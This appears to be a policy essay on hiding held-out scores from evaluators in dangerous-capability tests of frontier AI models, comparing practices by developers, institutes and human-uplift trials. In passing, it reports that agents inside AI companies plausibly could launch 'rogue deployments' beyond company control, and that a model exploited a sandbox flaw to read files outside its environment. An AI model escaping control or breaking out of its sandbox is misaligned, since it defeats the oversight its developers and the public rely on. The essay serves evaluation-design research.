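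OpenAI also wants time to fix what outside assessors find before they publish it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that this is one of seven principles the company has proposed for assessors. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. A developer can't fix a model's ability in the same way, but it could use the delay to dispute which runs should count toward a threshold score. A contract could therefore allow a delay for security flaws while requiring the assessor to register a fingerprint of the score immediately.

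The results become widely known inside Anthropic because the company shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so that people who spot a problem can raise it. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and those employees may include people who will work on eliciting the next model. They would start with a fair idea of what to expect, as would any team that knows past held-out scores. Sharing the reports this widely is probably still worthwhile, since 200 informed employees are a strong safeguard against a misleading report.

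### What the institutes advise

Government institutes give more detailed advice about splitting the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members come from nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its July 2026 guide keeps exploratory, tuning and final items separate, as described earlier, so an evaluator who follows it strictly is blind to the held-out score while tuning.

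Other advice in the guide could weaken that blind. The network advises evaluators to do small runs before the full one and confirm that the results are "broadly in the expected range". It also suggests comparing results with the developer's reported scores and investigating large differences. Both checks can catch real faults, but they lead evaluators to look for faults mainly when a score surprises them, and a team that expects a model to be below the threshold will be surprised only by a high score.

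The damage depends on which items the evaluators use. A trial on five exploratory items has a standard error of about 22 percentage points near the middle of the scale, so evaluators learn very little from it about whether the model would score above 50%. They would learn much more from a trial on 20 of the 100 held-out tasks. The guide recommends the exploratory set for the comparison with the developer's scores. For the small runs, it mentions subsets of the data but doesn't specify which set they come from. Evaluators who want to stay blinded should draw those subsets from the exploratory or tuning sets too.

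The guide also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. These records would help a reviewer find a final run that someone relabelled as debugging because they disliked the score.

In its glossary, the network describes preregistration as best practice and defines it as writing, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before starting to set up the model for testing. Drafting the report first makes evaluators decide what each possible score would mean. In the invented example, the draft might contain one conclusion for a score of 50 or more and another for a lower score, with blanks for the numbers. After unblinding, the team would have to explain any change to the wording.

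But the guide doesn't cover the tests that matter most for thresholds. It leaves out evaluations of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It also excludes expert assessments, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results. So it explains how to keep the final items separate, but not who should compare the final score with a threshold.

The UK AISI's elicitation checklist is partly meant to make experiments comparable across the institute. Researchers also report failed experiments as well as successful ones. The case for this effort is strong because, according to research AISI cites, elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power.

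Reporting failures makes it harder to publish only the flattering attempts. AISI's main reason for reporting them is to save colleagues from repeating experiments that didn't work. However, sharing results across a team conflicts with hiding them from part of it. Researchers could reconcile the two by sharing every result from the development tasks immediately and every held-out result after the freeze. AISI's description of the protocol doesn't mention such a delay or specify who may see scores during elicitation.

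AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, from people who can only write prompts to groups that can build complicated agent software. Evaluators should therefore also choose which attacker to represent before they see results. Suppose a model solves 38% of the tasks with simple prompts, 47% with standard tools and 56% with software written by specialists. If the threshold is 50%, the model crosses it only when the test represents the most capable attacker. A team that picks the attacker after seeing the scores can get whichever verdict it prefers, even if the test is run perfectly.

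The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates frontier models in partnership with American companies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide, AI 800-2, on which CAISI asked for comments in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and meant for anyone who tests AI systems, from developers to businesses that buy them. The international network drew heavily on the draft. According to the network's summary, the draft's main concerns include making results comparable between models, testing under realistic conditions and controlling costs. The draft gives general advice, so it doesn't show how CAISI staff handle scores when they test an unreleased model.

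NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a new programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on "blind data" in a sealed environment. Here, "blind" means keeping the test material from developers so that they can't train on it, rather than keeping results from evaluators. NIST provides common data, metrics and scoring, so it could act as a results custodian. It would only need to delay sending the score until the developer had frozen its setup.

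### What rules and reporting standards ask for

According to the network, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity roughly means that a test gives a sound answer under its own conditions. External validity means that the answer also holds in the real world, and reproducibility means that somebody else could get the same answer.

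Blinding mainly serves internal validity. If an evaluator stopped looking for bugs because the score had reached a convenient level, the score would be unsound even for the 100 tasks tested. A developer could present a blind as evidence that it meets the internal validity requirement, or rely on other evidence, such as an independent review of every exclusion. Blinding does not improve external validity when the tasks imitate real attacks poorly. A biased result can also be reproducible, since another team that uses the same unfixed software will get the same low score.

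Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessments for the European and Californian rules cover released models. They also cover models used only within the company in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. A blinding requirement under these rules might therefore not cover a hacking test on a model used only by staff.

Reporting standards make developers' choices visible. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for published reports on chemical and biological tests, which they developed after consulting 23 experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society. They note that developers usually write such reports on tight commercial schedules and often omit basic details of the method.

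Several items on the checklist would expose the biases that blinding is supposed to prevent. A report should state:

- which results would show that a model has, or lacks, the ability of concern
- the exact model version, the elicitation methods and the safeguards active during the test
- how many times the evaluators ran the test, with typical scores and a measure of uncertainty
- what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance
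- how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

In the invented example, a report of this kind couldn't give only the model's score of 47%. If the developer had run the test three times and obtained 47%, 51% and 53%, it would have to disclose that there were three runs, and a reader would ask for the other two scores. The item on interpretation time is also useful, because a team that receives a score of 51% the day before a planned release is under more pressure than one that receives it a month before.

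The checklist has no separate question about whether the elicitation team or the graders knew the scores. A developer could mention blinding when describing its grading process, but a report could satisfy every item without mentioning it. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer who honestly disclosed a badly biased procedure would do well on it.

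When details are too dangerous to publish, one proposal is for the developer to show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The same approach would suit blinding. An institute could inspect the access logs and confirm, without revealing anything about the tasks, that nobody on the elicitation team had opened the held-out results before the freeze.

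In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on good evaluation practice and organised the 730 recommendations they found into a framework that runs from a test's design to its publication. The framework includes preregistration, "splits & holdouts", pilot runs, and attempts to game the test. They also built a tool that gathers published results automatically, because people rarely fill in long forms by hand.

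The published results that the tool covered often lacked the information needed to check them. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% cut-off in 51.9% of cases.

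These figures come from public benchmarks in general, so they can't show how carefully developers document their tests of dangerous abilities. But they suggest that a score's distance from a threshold can depend on who measured it. A difference of that size could move a model's score from 47% to 50%.

Reuel and colleagues also left most decisions made during the process out of the tool, such as commitments before a run or changes in the middle of one, because published material rarely records them. They expect other systems, such as public registers of study plans, to record them. But these are the decisions that a known score can distort. Even a complete card might therefore show that a developer had used a held-out split without showing whether the team had looked at it.

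### Blinding in trials with people

Trials with human participants are the most likely place to find real blinding, because their designers borrow methods from medicine. Researchers randomly give some people access to an AI model and others only ordinary tools, such as internet search, then compare how well the groups do. The difference, often called uplift, corresponds more closely to a threshold than a benchmark score does. For example, Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education.

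*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. The researchers registered the trial in advance and describe it as investigator-blinded, a term for trials in which the researchers don't know who is in which group. The novices couldn't be blinded because they knew whether they could use language models.

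The models made no clear difference to the main outcome. The whole workflow was too hard for nearly everyone. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells, one of the five individual tasks (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

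The cell-growing result shows why blinding was worthwhile. The percentages correspond to 53 successes out of 77 and 42 out of 76, and a standard one-sided test on these counts gives the published p-value. If one failed attempt in the group with models had been counted as a success, the p-value would have fallen to about 0.04, below the conventional cut-off of 0.05. A researcher who knew the groups and hoped for a striking result would have needed only one lenient decision to get there. Because the study compared five tasks, one such p-value would still have been weak evidence, but it might well have been reported as the headline result.

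Newer models have far surpassed the ones the trial tested, so its findings are a poor guide to current risks. Its design remains more useful, because it suggests that researchers can at least partly blind a long, practical test of dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic has also run a controlled trial, described in its Claude 4 report, of whether its models help people acquire and plan biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues agree that such trials can be valuable, but less so if outsiders can't examine the method. Blinding is one part of the method that outsiders would want to examine.

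Hiding which group each participant was in works best when the outcome is physical. Cells either grow or die, and a photograph of them doesn't reveal whether the person who grew them had a chatbot. Written plans are harder to disguise, because participants may copy a model's phrasing. The earlier studies of medical AI had the same weakness.

Unlike a sealed held-out score, this type of blind hides from graders which group produced each piece of work, but anyone who counts the grades can still see how well each group did. Researchers sometimes go further by labelling the groups A and B until the statistical analysis is finished. With such labels, an analyst in the trial by Hong and colleagues who saw four successes in one group and five in the other couldn't have told which group had used the models.

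Coded labels would hide much less near a threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model doubles novices' success rate, and the two groups in a trial succeed 20% and 39% of the time. Almost anyone would guess which group had the model. The analyst would then know the result was just short of the threshold before deciding how to treat participants who dropped out. It would be safer to have blinded graders send their marks directly to a custodian and to fix the rules for dropouts before the trial begins.

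The elicitation team has less to do in these trials because the novices decide how to use the model. Its main work, such as removing the model's refusals or preparing instructions for participants, can finish before anyone is recruited. A developer could therefore seal every result until the end without preventing the kind of repairs that an agent test needs halfway through. Someone would still need to watch for accidents and rule-breaking by participants, but people who don't grade the results could do this.

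### Current practices compared

| Practice | Who uses or recommends it | What it hides or fixes | Does it keep the deciding score from the elicitation team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items for tuning and for the final score | The network | Hides the final items during tuning | Yes, until the final run |
| Draft reports written before testing begins | The network | Fixes the analysis and the meaning of each result | No |
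| Baselines, pilot studies and shared negative results | AISI | Fixes part of the experimental design | No rule in AISI's description |
| Indicative scores chosen in advance | OpenAI, for automated tests | Fixes the score that suggests a threshold | No |
| Approval of the assessment by senior executives | Anthropic | Separates the final decision from the testing | No rule in the policy's main sections |
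| Prompts kept from the model team | Google, for Gemini 2.5 assurance tests | Hides the questions | No, the team receives the main findings |
| Testing on sequestered data | NIST | Hides the data from developers | Not its purpose |
| Disclosure of preregistered conditions and numbers of runs | McCaslin and colleagues | Exposes selective reporting afterwards | No |
| Group membership hidden from researchers | Hong and colleagues | Hides which participants used a model | No, it hides the groups and not the totals |

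## What would blinding cost, and what else could do the job?

Few of these practices hide the deciding score from the people doing the elicitation. This may be partly because blinding uses up tasks and working days and delays results that the developer may urgently need.

### Fewer tasks and fewer days

In the invented example, the developer has 160 hacking tasks but compares the score on only 100 of them with the threshold. Near 50%, a score on 100 tasks has a 95% margin of error of 9.8 percentage points. Using all 160 would narrow it to 7.7. METR's rule requires the whole interval to lie below the threshold, so the highest score that passes after one run would rise from about 40% to 42%.

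A careful tester would give up this precision even without blinding. If the team tuned on all 160 tasks, the score would have a smaller margin of error but would probably be several points too high. Blinding uses up more tasks only when something goes wrong. If the team has to see ten held-out tasks to repair a fault, for example, the margin of error on the remaining 90 is 10.3 points.

Time is the larger burden. As a rough guess, the custody procedure takes nine and a half working days after tuning. The first five are one day for the sealed trial run, two and a half for five reviewers to read 20 transcripts each, and one and a half for repairs. The other four and a half are one day for the final run, two and a half for the second review, and one for resolving disputes. A careful unblinded test also needs the first five days, so blinding adds about four and a half.

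Outside evaluators often have less time than that in total. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). More recent examples come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list researched by an AI model and spot-checked by its author, miclchen. The UK's AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

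In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days but did not aim to check whether the model complied with any particular threshold. AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

The full procedure would take nearly all of METR's ten days and about half of the Code's 20. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own agent software or rerun failed tests. Missing a good elicitation method can lower a score by ten points, while uneven checking lowered it by about three in the earlier example. An outside evaluator with a week should therefore probably skip blinding and use the time for elicitation. The developer's own team is a better candidate for blinding because it has the model for longer.

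The model may also change significantly during the 20 days of a longer test. A freeze covers only one version, so if the developer trains the model further, the custodian has to repeat the sealed run, or somebody has to show that the change was too small to matter.

### Using a model before anyone knows the result

Staff often start using a model before its tests are finished. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the models helped the company's engineers with large software migrations during prerelease testing. If a model has already crossed a threshold, sealing its score delays the controls on this kind of use.

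OpenAI announced its warning about Astra the day after reaching that conclusion, which it based on evaluations from the previous few days. By then it was already pausing some internal work. Under a strict blind, that work might have continued for another week or two.

Besides misuse by outsiders, there is a danger that AI agents could escape the control of the companies that develop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (agents running outside the company's control). The agents could not have made these deployments robust against a serious effort to stop them, but METR expected robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

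The simplest protection is to apply the threshold's internal controls from the first sealed run until unblinding, whatever the score turns out to be. The developer then pays for a week or two of extra monitoring and loses some convenience. If it won't accept that, it needs rules for breaking the blind early, and it should write them before the first held-out run. They could look like this:

| Sign | Who decides | Who learns what | What happens to the test |
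|---|---|---|---|
| An agent acts against systems outside the test | The safety monitor, alone and at once | Security staff learn about the incident but not the score | The custodian repeats the task under tighter controls, and the blind continues |
| A sealed run reaches 60 of 100, after a quick check for cheating | The custodian, who has no discretion | Security staff and decision-makers learn that the model is above the threshold | The test ends, and the developer applies the safeguards |
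| Strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a working attack on a hardened system | The head of security or a government institute, in writing | Decision-makers learn the score so far | The score can count against the model but cannot clear it |
| The team can't repair a fault from its description | The custodian, after consulting a reviewer | The elicitation team sees the affected transcripts | Those tasks join the development split, and the others stay sealed |
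| Somebody leaks the score | The custodian | Everyone involved learns of the leak | The custodian uses fresh tasks, or the developer reports the test as unblinded |

The third rule, that a score obtained early can never clear a model, matters most for preventing abuse. Without it, a developer could declare an emergency, find that the model has solved 44 tasks so far, and stop the test there. The rule means the developer gains nothing by looking early, because it would still need a new sealed test on fresh tasks to clear the model.

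A score of 60% is the lowest at which the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold. If no alert comes, the team can infer that the score was below 60%. A team with a development score of 53% would then lower its estimate of the chance of reaching 50% from 64% to about 56%. This alert leaks a little information but gives a much earlier warning. The 70% alert suggested above would leak almost nothing but would miss many models that are clearly above the threshold.

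Minor incidents shouldn't break the blind. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside its environment, and Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The monitor could report such an incident to security staff without giving anyone the score.

### When a blind gains nothing

Blinding can make little difference when a model's results are very strong or very weak. While working on OpenAI's set of 20 recent flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported. Even a strongly biased team could hardly have made that result look reassuring. At the other extreme, a model that solves 12% of the development tasks will not reach 50% on the held-out ones.

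A test can also be too easy to inform the decision. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models have saturated the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between them. The Decoder reported in its headline that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. If a model solves 98 of 100 tasks and the threshold concerns something harder than any of them, the verdict has to rest on other evidence, so sealing the test score does not protect it.

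The verdict also matters less if the developer applies the safeguards regardless. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but still released it with the expanded biological safeguards used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For hacking, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) while it worked to make its filters block fewer harmless requests.

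Precautions like these give a team less reason to want a low score, provided they match what the higher level would require. If crossing the threshold would still bring a delay, stricter security or unwelcome publicity, the team may hope to stay below it.

So blinding is most useful when a decision depends on the score and the model is near the threshold. In the example, the developer could commit in advance to using the full procedure whenever the development score is between 35% and 65%, and an ordinary test otherwise. It should treat a model that scores above that range as having crossed the threshold.

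### Cheaper protections

| Alternative | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules without a blind | Changing the cut-off, scoring or exclusions after seeing the score | How hard people look for faults, and how they judge unclear cases |
| A fixed elicitation budget | Stopping because the score looks safe | Wasting the budget, or setting it too low |
| A rival team paid for raising the score | Weak elicitation | Lucky runs, cheating and biased exclusions |
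| A safety margin | Errors smaller than the margin | Larger errors, and unnecessary safeguards |
| Treating an uncertain model as above the threshold | Giving the model the benefit of the doubt | Bias, which more runs don't remove |
| Publication of every run | Reporting only the convenient runs | Faults that nobody looked for, and anything redacted |

Written rules would take the least effort to adopt, and current practice has gaps they could fill. In one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold but asks what higher number would have shown that it had. Anthropic could have named a figure beforehand, perhaps 20 days. But graders who knew that figure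 and which model they were assessing could still lean towards an estimate just below it, such as 19.

An organization may also distrust the number its own rule produces, as METR did after applying its standard rule for cheating to GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also change their rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects companies to alter or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act on an obviously risky model that hasn't technically crossed one.

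A fixed budget would have kept the team in the earlier example from quitting after its second round, at 48%. But the team could still have used the remaining two rounds on changes it didn't expect to help.

Paying a rival team would give somebody a reason to try harder. The developer could give both teams the same time and pay the rival if its setup scores at least five points higher. If the two setups are equally good and each team's score comes from 100 fresh tasks, the rival has about a 24% chance of winning the payment by luck. Averaging four such tests per team lowers this to 8%, but requires 800 tasks across both teams. The rival also has a reason to overlook cheating, so somebody with no stake in the payment should judge which runs are valid. The developer would also have to pay for elicitation twice.

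With a safety margin, the developer applies the safeguards at a lower score, such as 40% instead of 50%. A model that truly solves 52% of the tasks has a 31% chance of scoring below 50% on a 100-task test, or 54% if uneven checking lowers its score by three points. Its chance of scoring below 40% is under 1% without that bias and about 3% with it. The margin also causes more false alarms. Without any bias, a model that truly solves 42% of the tasks would trigger the safeguards about 69% of the time with a 40% cut-off, compared with 6% with a 50% cut-off.

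METR recommends a more principled version, in which the developer raises the measured score to allow for later training or elicitation, then compares it with the threshold. METR also once suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model was unlikely to pose a substantial risk if it scored below one hour on a scale based on how long tasks take people. GPT-5.6 Sol scores far above one hour on METR's later and somewhat different measure. Once every new model exceeds such a bound, developers have to replace it with a less cautious one, and they may choose it when they already know how their models score.

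Treating uncertain models as above the threshold works like a margin whose size depends on the amount of data. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A strict version of the rule might have led Anthropic to treat the model as above the threshold.

Automated AI research is an even closer case. One condition of Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Shortly before Mythos 5.2 came out, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that the threshold did not apply. METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold may not describe the same kind of speed, but if they do, the plausible range includes a doubling and the rule would have required the safeguards.

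Publishing every run would expose a developer who ran a test three times and reported only the lowest score. But transcripts of successful attacks are dangerous to publish, and companies have secrets to protect. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

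Outside reviewers can read material that isn't public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

### Would the alternatives be enough?

A developer could combine a ten-point margin, a fixed budget, written rules and an outside review of every run. The case for doing this without blinding is strong. Nobody has measured how much knowing the score biases capability tests, and the invented example suggests a few points. The margin would cover that, along with some of the error from poor elicitation, which blinding does little to fix. None of these measures delays a warning. They also work when the evidence is a mixture of benchmarks, surveys and expert opinion that no custodian could keep from the evaluators.

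Outside review without blinding has already found two problems that hiding a benchmark score would not have revealed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with weaknesses such as its sample size and question framing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

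The best reply is that the right margin depends on the size of the bias, which probably varies with the team, the model and the pressure to release. If every team lowered its scores by three points, lowering the cut-off by three points would cancel the bias, and blinding would be a waste of money. But biases from different sources can add up. If uneven checking lowers a score by three points and early stopping lowers it by another seven, a model whose true score is 52% has about a 31% chance of scoring below the lower cut-off of 40, the same as its chance of scoring below 50 with no bias. A team that knows the cut-off is 40 also has as much reason to hope for 39 as it had to hope for 49 when the cut-off was 50.

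More data doesn't remove bias. After 11 independent runs of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is only three points, so an average just below 47 would clear the model. A model exactly at the threshold should pass this test about 2.5% of the time. If bias lowered its scores by three points, it would pass about half the time, and the narrow interval would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

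Outside reviewers can catch some of this, but they usually arrive after the team has made its choices. They can see the fixes the team made, and sometimes a bug it missed, but not the better prompt that nobody tried because the score already looked safe. A fixed budget and a well-paid rival would reduce that risk. Whether they would reduce it as much as a blind depends on how large the bias is and how much it varies between teams. The experiment suggested earlier, in which only half of the teams see the held-out scores, could measure both if enough teams took part.
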